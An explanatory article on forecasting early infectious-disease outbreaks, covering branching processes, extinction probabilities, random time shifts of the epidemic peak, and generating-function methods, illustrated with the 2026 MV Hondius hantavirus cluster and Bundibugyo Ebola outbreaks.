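# Forecasting an outbreak from its first cases when chance and unknown parameters both matter

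## What does an early outbreak forecast have to predict, and what makes it uncertain?

An outbreak forecast gives probabilities for how many people an infectious disease will infect and when. Epidemiologists usually make one by fitting a mathematical model of transmission to the cases so far and running the model forward. Once thousands of people have the disease, the differences between them average out and the model can treat everyone as typical, but this doesn't work with only a handful of cases. *Stochastic spread* (Freiberger, 2024) gives the example of an infected traveller who may infect nobody by driving home alone, or start a large wave by taking a crowded train to a party. Those first few cases also provide nearly all the evidence about how contagious the disease is.

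On 2 May 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of severe respiratory illness among the 147 people aboard a cruise ship, the MV Hondius. Two days later there were seven cases, three of them fatal, according to WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026). Laboratories had confirmed hantavirus in two of the seven. People mostly catch hantaviruses from rodents, but this one turned out to be the Andes virus, which can also pass from person to person. A health ministry with citizens on board would have wanted to know whether the infections would die out, how many patients to expect over the next month and, if the virus spread ashore, when the epidemic would peak.

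A forecaster can learn little about any of this from seven cases. The outbreak stopped at 13 cases and three deaths, and by early July WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026) described it as contained. That same summer, outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, one of the causes of Ebola disease, took different courses in two neighbouring countries. On 6 June, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 515 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 19 in Uganda. A later WHO notice under the same title reported no new cases in Uganda between 21 June and the middle of July. The Congolese total had reached 12,550 by 2 December, by WHO's count. Security and contact tracing matter a great deal here, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. But anyone forecasting from Uganda's 19 cases in early June had to allow for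 both a halt in new cases and a large outbreak.

A forecast gives the probabilities of what will happen, taking into account uncertainty about behaviour and policy, while a projection describes what would happen under certain assumptions, for instance that nobody changes their behaviour. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, but add that projections can be combined into a forecast. This requires a set of projections that covers the important uncertainties, and someone willing to assign a probability to each set of assumptions. The forecast is then the weighted mixture of the projections. The distinction matters most when the results are checked, because observed data can show that a forecast was wrong but do not really test a projection whose assumptions failed.

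Forecasts also differ in time horizon, with short-term ones looking one to four weeks ahead and medium-term ones running up to the peak. Beyond a few weeks, people's reactions to the epidemic become hard to foresee. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of long-range COVID-19 projections in the United States, gives this as one reason for using defined scenarios at that range. Most medium-term statements about a young outbreak are therefore projections, even when they are called forecasts.

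### Reproduction number, generation interval and growth rate

The reproduction number, R, is the mean number of people whom one infected person infects. If R is above 1, infections grow on average, and if it is below 1 they decline. R does not measure how fast infections spread, so a disease with an R of 2 could double its new infections every four days or every four months.

The timing comes from the infectivity profile, which is a person's rate of infecting others as a function of the time a since that person's own infection. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, write the profile τ(a) as a product:

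τ(a) = R × g(a)

Here g(a) is a probability density, so the area under it is 1 and the area under the profile is R. The density g describes the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infection of someone they infect. *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics* defines this interval exactly by a sampling procedure, which takes a group of infected people, picks one person at random from everyone they infect, and measures the time between the infector's infection and that person's. Because people rarely know when they were infected, field teams mostly record the serial interval, the time between the infector's first symptoms and those of the person infected, and use it in place of the generation interval.

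R and g together fix the growth rate, r, the exponential rate at which expected infections increase early on. Let i(t) be the number of new infections per day at time t. The people infected a days ago numbered i(t − a), and each of them now infects others at the rate τ(a). Today's new infections are the sum of these contributions over all a. If infections grow like e^(rt), the group infected a days ago is smaller than today's by the factor e^(−ra). Substituting this and cancelling i(t) from both sides leaves the Lotka–Euler equation:

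1 = R ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da, with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

For a new disease, people can usually observe r, the slope of the case curve on a logarithmic scale, and must infer R from it. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, point out that this inference is ambiguous. The equation requires the whole distribution g, which nobody knows early in an outbreak.

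A worked case shows the size of the problem. When g is a gamma distribution (a flexible curve with a single hump), the integral has a closed form, which the online mathematics magazine Plus gives as

R = (1 + rκG)^(1/κ)

where G is the mean generation interval and κG² its variance. Suppose that cases double every five days, so that r is about 0.139 per day. Czuppon and colleagues used a gamma distribution with a mean of 5.5 days and κ of about 0.15 for the virus that causes COVID-19. With those values R comes out at 2.06. Keep the mean at 5.5 days but let the intervals follow an exponential distribution (κ = 1), as the simplest models do, and R falls to 1.76. If every interval lasts exactly 5.5 days, R is 2.14, and Wallinga and Lipsitch showed that this case of identical intervals is always the upper bound for a given growth rate and mean. The mean matters more than the shape. With a mean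 of 11 days and the original κ, the same case curve implies an R of 3.94.

This may not matter for next week's case count, since all four versions grow at the same rate, but it matters a lot for the peak. Without interventions, an epidemic stops growing roughly when the share of people still susceptible falls to 1/R, because each infected person then infects one other on average. That happens after about 43% of the population has been infected if R is 1.76, and about 75% if R is 3.94. Short-term forecasts therefore depend mostly on r, while medium-term forecasts also depend on R.

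### The SIR model as equations and as a random process

The standard simple model of an epidemic is the SIR model, which Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi (2026), in *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*, trace to work by Kermack and McKendrick in 1927. It divides a population of N people into those susceptible to the disease, those infectious and those recovered. Write S and I for the first two numbers. An infectious person makes infectious contacts at the rate β, of which a fraction S/N reach somebody susceptible, and recovers at the rate γ. As differential equations:

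dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

An infectious period lasts 1/γ on average, so R = β/γ. While nearly everyone is susceptible, the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I, so the growth rate r is β − γ. The generation intervals are exponentially distributed with mean 1/γ, which makes SIR the κ = 1 case above. The model is deterministic, so each set of parameters and starting values gives exactly one epidemic curve.

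The same rates also define a random process, in which S and I are whole numbers that change one person at a time. The next event is either an infection, which happens at the rate βSI/N and moves one person from S to I, or a recovery, which happens at the rate γI. Both the type of event and the time until it happens are random. Early on, when S is close to N, the next event is an infection with probability β/(β + γ), or R/(R + 1). With an R of 1.5, this probability is 60%, so an outbreak with one case has a 40% chance of ending at the first event, even though R is above 1.

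The random SIR model is awkward to analyse because the infection rate depends on how many susceptible people are left. At the start that dependence hardly matters, and dropping it gives a branching process, a random model in which each infected person infects others independently, with no shortage of susceptible people. It works like a family tree, with infections in place of births. The approximation fails once infected people begin to contact people who have already had the disease. If k people have been infected so far, the next contact reaches one of them with a probability of about k/N, and adding this up over the first k infections gives roughly k²/2N wasted contacts. That number stays small until k is in the region of the square root of N. Curran-Sebastian, Andersen and Bhatt (2024), in *Modelling the Stochastic Importation Dynamics and Establishment of Novel Pathogenic Strains*, cite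 proofs of a limit of this order. In a city of a million the branching process is thus good for something like the first thousand infections. (More general versions let the infectious period and the infectivity profile take any shape.)

### Why a deterministic curve cannot die out

In the deterministic SIR model with R above 1, the early number of infectious people is I(0)e^(rt), which rises from the start. It would rise even from a hundredth of a case, because the equations don't require I to be a whole number. After the peak, I falls towards zero but never reaches it. The model therefore cannot produce extinction, the end of transmission by chance before the outbreak becomes large. No choice of parameters with R above 1 changes this, and lowering R below 1 would make the outbreak certain to die out, when in reality it only might.

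The branching process gives the missing probability in a few lines. Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one infectious person dies out. If the first event is a recovery, with probability γ/(β + γ), the outbreak is over. If it is an infection, there are now two infectious people whose chains of infection run independently. Both chains have to die out, and the probability of that is q². Hence

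q = γ/(β + γ) + [β/(β + γ)] q²

which rearranges to (q − 1)(βq − γ) = 0. The solutions are q = 1 and q = γ/β = 1/R.

Let q(t) be the probability that the outbreak has died out by time t. It starts at 0 and changes at the rate γ − (β + γ)q + βq², an equation that Curran-Sebastian and colleagues give for this special case. The rate is positive at first and falls to zero at the smaller of the two solutions, so q(t) levels off there and the smaller solution is the one that applies. The extinction probability from one case is therefore 1/R when R is above 1, and extinction is certain when R is 1 or less. With an R of 1.5, 67% of outbreaks that start from one case die out, most of them quickly. If the infectious period averages five days, 56% of all such outbreaks die out within ten days.

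If n people are infectious at the start, the outbreak dies out only if all n chains of transmission die out, which has probability (1/R)^n. For an R of 1.5 and ten people, this is under 2%. Extinction is a serious possibility only while very few people are infectious, which is when planners first ask about it.

The extinction probability is 1/R in the SIR model, but in general it depends on the whole distribution of the number of people each case infects, not only on R. Czuppon and colleagues explain that the extinction probability, q, equals the probability that the first person infects nobody, plus the probability that they infect one person times q, plus the probability that they infect two times q², and so on. In the SIR model the distribution is broad because some people recover almost at once and others stay infectious for a long time. With a Poisson distribution, which is narrower,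 an R of 1.5 gives an extinction probability of 42% instead of 67%. Superspreading, where a few people cause most infections, raises the extinction probability for the same R.

### Chance, unknown parameters and missing cases

Demographic randomness is the variation between outbreaks with identical parameters, due to who happens to infect whom and when. Parameter uncertainty is imperfect knowledge of fixed quantities such as R and the infectivity profile. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

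Each real outbreak happens only once, so nobody can observe demographic randomness by itself. Modellers either calculate it from the equations of a random model, as with the extinction probability above, or simulate the same outbreak many times. Freiberger shows ten simulated outbreaks by Curran-Sebastian. Five die out straight away, one lingers for about 70 days before dying out, and four grow into epidemics that take off at quite different times. An outbreak that survives keeps its early lead or delay, called its time shift, long after chance has stopped mattering from day to day. For the cruise ship, Subedi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Scenario Analysis of Andes Virus Outbreak aboard MV Hondius Cruise Ship*, ran a random model 1,000 times for each of several starting situations. The situation that most often produced an outbreak as large as the real one had two people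 boarding with silent infections and an R of 2.12, falling to 0.96 from day 35. Of those runs, 58.5% reached five cases and 11.6% reached the actual 13. The runs stopped at day 45, about two and a half average incubation periods after boarding, so some of the small outbreaks may not have ended.

The two values of R, 2.12 and 0.96, came from an earlier Andes virus outbreak in Argentina, before and after control measures. On 4 May, four of the seven known patients on the ship were alive. If those four were infectious, nobody else was, and the branching formula applied, the probability of extinction would have been (1/2.12)^4, or about 5%, with an R of 2.12, and 100% with an R of 0.96. With a single infectious case and an R of 2.12, it would have been 47%, so chance would have mattered a great deal. With four cases, the forecast depends almost entirely on which R is right. Data from the outbreak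 did little to settle that. When Subedi and colleagues tried to estimate R from all 13 cases, the estimates clustered near the highest value they had allowed, first when that was 3 and again when they raised it to 4.

Many forecasts account only for parameter uncertainty. They run a deterministic model with many plausible parameter values and report the spread of the curves. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, measured the effect of leaving out chance, using the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in Hong Kong. They fitted a transmission rate that changed over time, took the upper end of the fitted range, and simulated the epidemic from its start with chance included. Some simulated epidemics died out early, while others grew to more than six times the size of the real one. In a forecast from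 day 60, when transmission was already declining, adding chance widened the range by a factor of only 1.3. This fits the extinction formula, since chance has most of its effect while cases are few.

A forecast is also uncertain because nobody knows how many people are infected today. This is a separate problem from not knowing R, and modellers call an estimate of the present state a nowcast. The first patient on the ship fell ill on 6 April, 26 days before WHO heard of the cluster, and four of the 13 cases never had a public date of first symptoms, even though the group was small and on a passenger list. In the Congolese Ebola outbreak, most new cases in July came from unknown chains of transmission, a WHO official said in WPLG's *Majority of new Ebola cases are ‘from unknown chains of transmission’* (2026), so most of the infectors were people nobody had been following.

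The effects of reporting delay and under-counting multiply. In a study of a new COVID-19 variant in Britain, Czuppon and colleagues assumed that testing found about a quarter of infections, on average seven days after they occurred. Under those assumptions, in the outbreak that doubles every five days, missed infections contribute a factor of 4 and a week of unseen growth a factor of about 2.6, so ten reported cases correspond to roughly a hundred infections. Undercounting infectious people also makes extinction look more likely than it is. With an R of 1.76 in the SIR model, the chance that the outbreak dies out is 57% if one person is infectious and 6% if five are.

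## Why does early chance still matter once an outbreak is large?

Two outbreaks with identical parameters can peak weeks apart, and nearly all of that gap arises by chance during the first few infections. Both outbreaks may spend much of their growth with thousands of people infectious, when chance effects average out from day to day, but nothing in this later growth removes the early gap.

A disease from which nobody recovers shows this most simply. Suppose that one person is infectious at the start and that each infectious person infects others at the rate β. When i people are infectious, the wait for the next infection has a mean of 1/(βi) and a standard deviation of the same size. The time an outbreak takes to reach a given size is the sum of these waits. Their means add up to roughly log(size)/β (log is the natural logarithm throughout), which keeps growing. Their variances add up to

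(1/β²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

and the sum in the brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The first wait alone contributes 61% of that, and the first ten waits 94%. The standard deviation of the arrival time is therefore about 1.28/β, whether the outbreak is reaching a thousand cases or a million. Barbour, Chigansky and Klebaner (2015), in *On the emergence of random initial conditions in fluid limits*, use these waits in a one-page proof that the early variation carries over into the later course of growth, even after growth slows down as the population nears its limit.

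### The limit W

Recovery makes the waits harder to use, because the number of infectious people can then go down as well as up. It is easier to compare the outbreak with its own mean. Take the SIR branching process, with infection rate β and recovery rate γ, and let I(t) be the number of infectious people at time t, starting from n. The mean of I(t) is n e^(rt), with r = β − γ. Dividing out the growth gives

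W(t) = I(t) e^(−rt)

On average, W(t) neither rises nor falls. If 20 people are infectious now, the expected number after a further time s is 20e^(rs), and dividing by the extra growth brings back the present value. (Probabilists call such a process a martingale.) Only chance moves W(t), and it does so in steps that keep shrinking. Every infection or recovery changes I(t) by one, and so changes W(t) by e^(−rt). These events happen at the rate (β + γ)I(t), and each adds e^(−2rt) to the variance. The variance therefore builds up at an average rate of n(β + γ)e^(−rt), which over all time comes to

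variance of W = n(β + γ)/(β − γ)

Because this total variance is finite, W(t) converges to a limit, W, which differs from one outbreak to the next. W is zero if the outbreak dies out and positive if it survives. A fraction e^(−rt) of the variance arises after time t. Half of the variance has arisen by the time the mean outbreak has doubled once, and 90% after three and a third doublings.

### From W to a time shift

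Once W(t) has settled, the number of infectious people is close to We^(rt). The mean curve is E[W]e^(rt), where E[W], the mean of W, equals the starting number n. An outbreak with a W of twice the mean has twice as many infectious people as the mean curve at every moment, which is the number the mean curve will reach one doubling time later. In general,

We^(rt) = E[W]e^(r(t + τ)), with τ = (log W − log E[W])/r

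The time shift, τ, is positive for an outbreak that runs ahead of the mean curve and negative for one that runs behind. *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (Morris, Maclean and Black, 2023) derives τ by equating the two exponential curves.

So far, this argument covers only the period when susceptible people are plentiful. The time shift persists after that because the SIR equations depend on the current values of S and I, not on the date. An outbreak that is six days ahead of the mean curve reaches the same values six days earlier. By the time susceptible people begin to run short, so many people are infectious that chance hardly matters, and both outbreaks follow the same equations from the same point. If Z(t) is the full deterministic solution, the real outbreak is close to Z(t + τ).

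Baker, Chigansky and colleagues (2018), in *Persistence of small noise and random initial conditions*, describe the same result by making the starting value random instead of shifting time. For the SIR model, this means running the deterministic equations from a random number W of infectious people instead of n. W need not be a whole number, so an outbreak that started slowly from one case may be equivalent to a deterministic epidemic that began with a twentieth of a case.

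### The theorem and its history

In the mid-1950s, Kendall and Whittle proposed that an epidemic in the SIR model should behave like a branching process while infections are few, and increasingly like a solution of the deterministic equations as the numbers grow. Metz (1978), in *The epidemic in a closed population with all susceptibles equally vulnerable*, extended Kendall's approach to diseases in which infectivity varies over the course of an infection. He conjectured that all large outbreaks in a large population have essentially the same form and differ only by a random shift in time, given by the logarithm of W. Metz, a theoretical biologist, asked mathematicians to prove the conjecture.

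As Metz reports, Diekmann had already proved one half of the argument in 1976. In the deterministic model, a smaller initial infection takes longer to grow into a visible epidemic, so Diekmann measured time from the moment when the density of susceptible people falls to a chosen level. Measured this way, the epidemic curves converge to a single limiting curve as the initial infection shrinks, and that curve is unique apart from shifts in time. Grasman and Matkowsky reached a similar conclusion by approximation. They found that the rest of the epidemic's course is settled once the infected share passes a small fixed value, and that the time needed to reach that value grows like minus the logarithm of the initial share. So even without randomness, the size of a small initial infection has very little effect on anything except the epidemic's timing.

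Kurtz showed in 1970 that random population models of this type stay close to their differential equations over any fixed period if the population size N is large. This result still holds for an outbreak that begins with a few cases, but it is useless there because the infected share starts near zero and, under the equations, stays near zero over any fixed period. An outbreak takes a time of about (log N)/r to reach a sizeable fraction of the population, which is longer than any fixed period once N is large enough.

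Barbour, Hamza and colleagues (2013), in *Escape from the boundary in Markov population processes*, closed this gap. Their theorem covers models in which

- the rate of each kind of event depends smoothly on the shares of the population in each state, and not on the date;
- infected people act independently of one another while they are rare, and their expected number grows;
- every type of infected person can eventually give rise to every other type, which matters in models with several stages of infection;
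- the number of people infected at the start stays fixed as N increases.

The SIR model with R above 1 meets these conditions. The first part of the theorem concerns the period until the outbreak either dies out or reaches about N^(7/12) infectious people. During that period one can construct the epidemic and the branching process together so that they agree exactly, except with a probability that vanishes as N grows. If the outbreak survives, it reaches this size at a time very close to

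(1/r) × ((7/12) log N − log W)

The second part is that from then on, the proportions in the population stay close to the time-shifted deterministic path through the rest of the growth phase and for any fixed time afterwards. This includes the peak but not the very end of the epidemic, when few people are infectious and chance matters again.

The exponent 7/12 is halfway between 1/2 and 2/3. The second part of the proof needs a starting size above N^(1/2), and the branching process remains accurate up to any power of N below 2/3. In a city of a million, N^(1/2) is 1,000 people, N^(7/12) is about 3,200 and N^(2/3) is 10,000. Counting wasted contacts gives a smaller upper limit of roughly 1,000 infections, because it tests whether the branching process matches the epidemic person by person when both use the same contacts. The limit of 10,000 only requires their probabilities to match. At k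 = 3,200 infections, about five contacts (k²/2N) have been wasted, so the person-by-person match has already failed. But ordinary chance varies the count by about √k, or 57, so five missing infections make no detectable difference to the probabilities. The effect of wasted contacts becomes detectable against this variation only when k approaches N^(2/3).

The theorem does not specify how large a population must be for the approximation to be accurate, since the size of the error differs between models. Morris and colleagues tested this by simulating an SIR model with an added latent stage, an R of 1.7, a mean latent period of two days and a mean infectious period of three. They recorded when each surviving outbreak reached 5% of the population. With a population of 1,000, the simulated time shifts clearly differed from the calculated distribution. At 10,000 the differences were small, and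 they kept shrinking in larger populations. The approximation should therefore be good for a town. An outbreak on a cruise ship with 147 people on board has no long exponential phase, so simulating the random model directly is safer.

Real infections do not follow the SIR model's infectivity profile. Barbour and Reinert (2013), in *Approximating the epidemic curve*, prove the corresponding result for a wide range of profiles. They need the number of people whom one person infects to have a finite variance and a mean above 1, and they exclude diseases whose generation intervals come only in multiples of some fixed unit. In their result, the share of people still susceptible at the time

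(log N − log W + u)/r

is close to a fixed function of u. (W here counts everyone infected so far, which changes its scale.) Chance enters only through log W, and the size of the population only through log N. A tenfold larger city has its peak later by (log 10)/r, or 3.3 doubling times, but the spread due to luck stays the same.

Both theorems still assume that an infectious person is equally likely to meet anyone in the population, or at least anyone of a given type. Metz thought that, in practice, his most restrictive assumption was probably that all susceptible people are equally vulnerable. When an epidemic moves from city to city, each new city has its own first few cases, so a single time shift for the whole country may describe the epidemic poorly.

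### The SIR model with rates of 0.95 and 0.5

Morris and colleagues illustrate the theory with an SIR epidemic that starts from one infectious person in a population of a million. The infection rate β is 0.95 and the recovery rate γ is 0.5, so if time is measured in days, people stay infectious for two days on average. The growth rate r is then 0.45 per day, R is 1.9, and the extinction probability q is 0.5/0.95, or 0.526.

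In this model the distribution of W has a simple form. Among outbreaks that are still going at time t, the number of infectious people follows a geometric distribution, like the number of tosses that a heavily weighted coin needs to produce its first head. When the mean of a geometric distribution is large, it is practically the same as an exponential distribution. The mean of W then follows from simple accounting. Over all outbreaks W averages 1, and the 52.6% that die out contribute nothing, so the other 47.4% must average 1/0.474, or 2.11. Hence, for any w of zero or more,

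P(W > w) = (1 − q)e^(−(1 − q)w)

(The worked example in Barbour, Hamza and colleagues leaves out the factor 1 − q in the exponent, which would place every surviving outbreak in this case about 1.7 days too late.)

The time shift is (log W)/r, since E[W] is 1. The logarithm of an exponential variable has a standard deviation of π/√6, about 1.28, whatever its mean. The standard deviation of the shift is therefore 1.28/r, or 2.85 days, and the central 95% of its distribution spans 4.98/r, or about 11 days. In the deterministic solution the peak is at day 30.1, and applying the shift to it gives the following range for outbreaks that survive.

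| Outbreak | W | Time shift (days) | Peak (day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (2.5% are slower) | 0.053 | −6.5 | 36.6 |
| Median | 1.46 | +0.8 | 29.2 |
| Fast (2.5% are faster) | 7.79 | +4.6 | 25.5 |

The distribution has a longer tail towards delay, because an outbreak can stay at one or two cases for a long time, but there is a limit to how quickly it can start growing.

During exponential growth, the fast outbreak in the table has 146 times as many infectious people as the slow one on any given day. The two have the same R and the same infectivity profile, and neither is extremely unlikely. Someone comparing their case counts on day 15 could easily conclude that the diseases were different, or that one health department was much better than the other at controlling its outbreak.

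The standard deviation of 1.28/r and the 95% range of 4.98/r apply to every SIR outbreak that starts from one case, because the infection and recovery rates affect them only through their difference, r. Slower growth makes the timing of the peak more uncertain. If cases double every five days, the standard deviation is 9.3 days and the 95% range covers 36 days. Even a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly and the day the first infectious person arrived could not say which of five weeks would contain the peak. Other infectivity profiles change the distribution of W and therefore the multipliers, which usually have to be computed numerically, but both widths remain inversely proportional to r.

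### The date of the peak and its height

Since the outbreak follows Z(t + τ), it peaks at the deterministic peak time minus the shift τ, so a positive shift makes the peak earlier. Morris and colleagues write a plus sign here, which contradicts their own formula. Because the distribution is lopsided, the sign affects more than the average. With a plus, the range in the table would run from day 23.6 to day 34.6, with its long tail on the early side. *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* (2023) recommends giving a window of likely peak times, which is a clear improvement on the single date from a deterministic model.

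The height of the peak is much less uncertain. Dividing the second SIR equation by the first removes time altogether and leaves

dI/dS = −1 + N/(RS)

This describes a path on a graph of I against S. Every outbreak that starts with a few cases in a susceptible population sets off from practically the same corner of the graph and has to follow the same path. Luck decides when it moves along the path. The top of the path lies where S is N/R, and at that point

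I = N × (1 − (1 + log R)/R)

With an R of 1.9, the peak is 13.6% of the population, or about 136,000 people in a city of a million. W does not appear in the formula. The large phase of the epidemic adds some randomness, but Barbour, Hamza and colleagues recall from Kurtz's work that it is of the order of the square root of N. Here that is roughly a thousand people, under 1% of the peak.

Early chance affects mainly the date of the peak, rather than its height, only if nothing in the model happens on a fixed date. Suppose the authorities close schools on day 15, whatever the state of the outbreak. In the example, the central 95% of surviving outbreaks have between about 46 and 6,700 infectious people on that day. The closure would come almost at the beginning of one epidemic and ten days before the natural peak of another, and it could change the heights of their peaks by quite different amounts.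 A change of season could do the same. If the authorities instead act when cases reach a set number, the timing of the action depends on the outbreak's size, and chance again affects mainly the date of the peak.

### Why surviving outbreaks tend to start fast

The mean curve averages over all outbreaks, including those that die out. In the example, surviving outbreaks are on average 2.11 times as large as the mean curve, because extinct outbreaks count as zero in the average. This happens even if no one is more infectious than usual. An outbreak that by chance has several infections before its first recoveries is both larger and less likely to die out, so a disproportionate share of the survivors grew quickly at first. They later grow at the ordinary rate r but stay larger than the mean curve. For the same reason, estimates of r from the first weeks of a surviving outbreak can be too high.

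Miller, Davoudi and colleagues (2018) used an SIR model with an infection rate of 1.5 and a recovery rate of 1 in *Epidemics with general generation interval distributions*. They examined the probability that a random outbreak has already reached 1,000 infected people by the time the deterministic equations reach that number. They concluded that an epidemic, if it happens, is likely to happen faster than the deterministic equations predict, and warned that planners who rely on these equations may prepare measures that are too small and too late.

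This is right for their rates. The probability that a surviving outbreak from one case is ahead of the deterministic curve is e^(−(1 − q)), which is 72% with an R of 1.5 and 62% in the example with an R of 1.9. But when R is above about 3.3, fewer than half of the surviving outbreaks are ahead. Few outbreaks of a very contagious disease die out, so excluding those that do barely changes the average, and a minority of very fast outbreaks pulls the mean above the typical outbreak. Surviving outbreaks are still larger than the deterministic curve on average, by a factor of 1/(1 − q), but the typical one runs slightly late. The warning to planners is therefore most useful for diseases with a modest R.

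### Starting with more cases

If n people are infectious at the start, each begins an independent chain of infections, and W is the sum of n independent copies of the one-case W. Its mean is n and its variance is n times as large as before, so relative to the squared mean the variance is

(β + γ)/(n(β − γ))

which equals (R + 1)/(n(R − 1)). With the rates of 0.95 and 0.5 it is 3.22/n. The square root of this, divided by r, approximates the standard deviation of the time shift when n is large. It gives 0.40 days for 100 initial cases. For small n it is unreliable. It gives 3.99 days for one initial case, which is too high, and 1.99 days for four, which is too low. The table has the exact values for surviving outbreaks.

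| Infectious people at the start | Probability of extinction | Standard deviation of the time shift (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 2.85 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 2.48 |
| 10 | 0.16% | 1.57 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.41 |

Starting with four cases instead of one nearly removes the risk of extinction but hardly improves the forecast of timing, because several of the four chains usually die out. In 30% of the outbreaks that survive, only one chain survives, and the outbreak then depends on one person's luck almost as much as if it had started with a single case. Starting with ten cases improves the forecast noticeably, and with a hundred, chance shifts the timing by only a few hours either way.

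Starting with four cases also removes the tendency to run ahead. The surviving outbreaks are on average only 8% larger than the mean curve, and 44% of them are ahead of it. Miller and colleagues likewise found that the gap between the random and deterministic arrival times narrows as the number of initial infections increases. In the model with a latent stage, Morris and colleagues found a wide distribution with a long tail of delays when the outbreak started with one infected person. When it started with 15 people in the latent stage and 10 infectious, the distribution was narrower, more symmetrical and centred near zero.

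The number of cases needed for a predictable outbreak depends on R. The relative variance is 3.22/n when R is 1.9 and 11/n when R is 1.2, so the outbreak with the lower R needs more than three times as many infectious people to be equally predictable. It also grows more slowly, so the same variation in log W shifts its timing by more days.

In a forecast, n should be the number of people infectious on the day the forecast begins, however long the outbreak has already lasted, because n already reflects any lead or delay from before that day. If a hundred people are infectious that day, chance will shift the future curve only slightly. But n has to be estimated from incomplete reports, and an error in n by a factor of c shifts the whole curve by (log c)/r, where r is the growth rate. If cases double every five days and the true number of infectious people is ten times the number assumed, the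 peak comes 17 days earlier than forecast. That shift is nearly twice the standard deviation that chance produces in an outbreak starting from a single case.

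## How can the distribution of early case numbers be calculated?

In the SIR branching process, a forecaster can calculate the probability of any case count with a one-line formula based on the geometric distribution. The formula assumes constant infection and recovery rates, which few diseases have, and Czuppon and colleagues point out that the timing of transmission especially matters while an outbreak is small. More realistic models have no such simple formula, but a computer can still calculate the whole distribution without simulating outbreaks.

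### A general branching process

Curran-Sebastian and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Mathematical Biosciences* in 2025, use a general branching process, also known as a Crump-Mode-Jagers process. It has three ingredients:

- L(a), the probability that a person's infectious period has ended by time a after infection, with density ℓ(a);
- k(a), which describes how strongly a person who is still infectious transmits at time a after infection;
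- ρ(t), a transmission rate that applies to everyone on date t and can change with behaviour or control measures.

On date t, somebody infected a days ago who is still infectious infects others at random at the rate ρ(t)k(a). Somebody who has recovered infects nobody. Averaged over people, the infectivity profile is therefore ρk(a)(1 − L(a)), and with a constant ρ the reproduction number is the area under it:

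R = ρ ∫ k(a)(1 − L(a)) da

Lv, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases*, build their infectivity profile in the same way, from the transmission rate at each time since infection and the probability of still being infectious then. If ρ changes, R depends on the date of infection and on later events. For example, a person infected the day before a lockdown infects fewer people than someone infected a week earlier.

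Infectious periods vary from person to person in this model, but k(a) is the same for everyone, so it includes little superspreading.

### Generating functions

A probability generating function stores a list of probabilities as the coefficients of a polynomial or power series. Suppose that an infected person infects nobody with probability 0.3, one person with probability 0.3 and two people with probability 0.4, which makes R equal to 1.1. The generating function is

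f(s) = 0.3 + 0.3s + 0.4s²

In the generating function f(s), each exponent of s is a number of people that one person might infect, and the coefficient is the probability of that number. The coefficient of s², for example, is the probability of two infections. The variable s itself doesn't represent anything in the outbreak. If two people infect others independently, the generating function for their total infections is f(s)², because multiplying powers of s adds their exponents.

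To get the second generation, meaning the people infected by those whom the first person infected, replace s by f(s):

f(f(s)) = 0.426 + 0.162s + 0.252s² + 0.096s³ + 0.064s⁴

The second generation has no cases with probability 42.6% and four cases with probability 6.4%. Setting s to 0 in the generating function for that generation gives the probability of no cases, and the slope at s = 1 gives the mean, which is 1.21 here.

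*Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (Boudreau and St-Onge, 2026) uses the same method to account for incomplete reporting, replacing s with 1 − p + ps when surveillance finds each case with probability p. If p is 20% in the small example, the probability of no reported cases in the second generation is f(f(0.8)), or 79%. Almost half of those outbreaks do have second-generation cases, but none are reported.

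A forecast needs case numbers by date, though, and generations overlap in time. Boudreau and St-Onge deal with this by moving forward one day at a time. In their version of the SIR model, an infectious person recovers by the next day with probability μ and meanwhile causes a Poisson-distributed number of infections with mean β. A Poisson number with mean m has the generating function e^(m(s − 1)), so one infectious person today leads to

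G(s) = [μ + (1 − μ)s] e^(β(s − 1))

infectious people tomorrow. The first factor covers the person's own recovery, and the second covers the new infections. With μ = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the outbreak is over after one day with probability G(0), or 15%. Applying G to itself repeatedly gives the distribution after two days, three days and so on.

### The integral equation

In the general branching process, what a person does tomorrow depends on how long ago they were infected, so applying one function repeatedly no longer works. Let I(t) be the number of infectious people at time t, starting from one newly infected person, and let Q(t, s) be its generating function. For a constant ρ, Curran-Sebastian and colleagues use the equation

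Q(t, s) = s(1 − L(t)) exp(ρ ∫₀ᵗ [Q(t − a, s) − 1] k(a) da) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(ρ ∫₀ᵃ [Q(t − u, s) − 1] k(u) du) ℓ(a) da

The two terms correspond to what may have happened to the first person. With probability 1 − L(t), that person is still infectious at time t. They then count as one case, which contributes the factor s, and they have been infecting others the whole time. Anyone they infected at time a started a chain that has been running for t − a, with generating function Q(t − a, s). Because the infections occur at random in time, their combined effect has the exponential form of the Poisson generating function, with Q in place of s.

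The second term covers the case where the first infected person recovered at an earlier time a. That person contributes no factor s and could infect others only up to time a. The outer integral averages over all possible recovery times.

With constant infection and recovery rates and s = 0, the equation reduces to the one for the extinction probability in the SIR model.

Q appears on both sides of the equation, but the right-hand side uses it only for chains that started later and so have run for less time. The equation can therefore be solved in small time steps, starting from Q = s at time 0. Replacing the integrals with sums over steps of length Δ gives Q at Δ from its value at 0, Q at 2Δ from its values at 0 and Δ, and so on.

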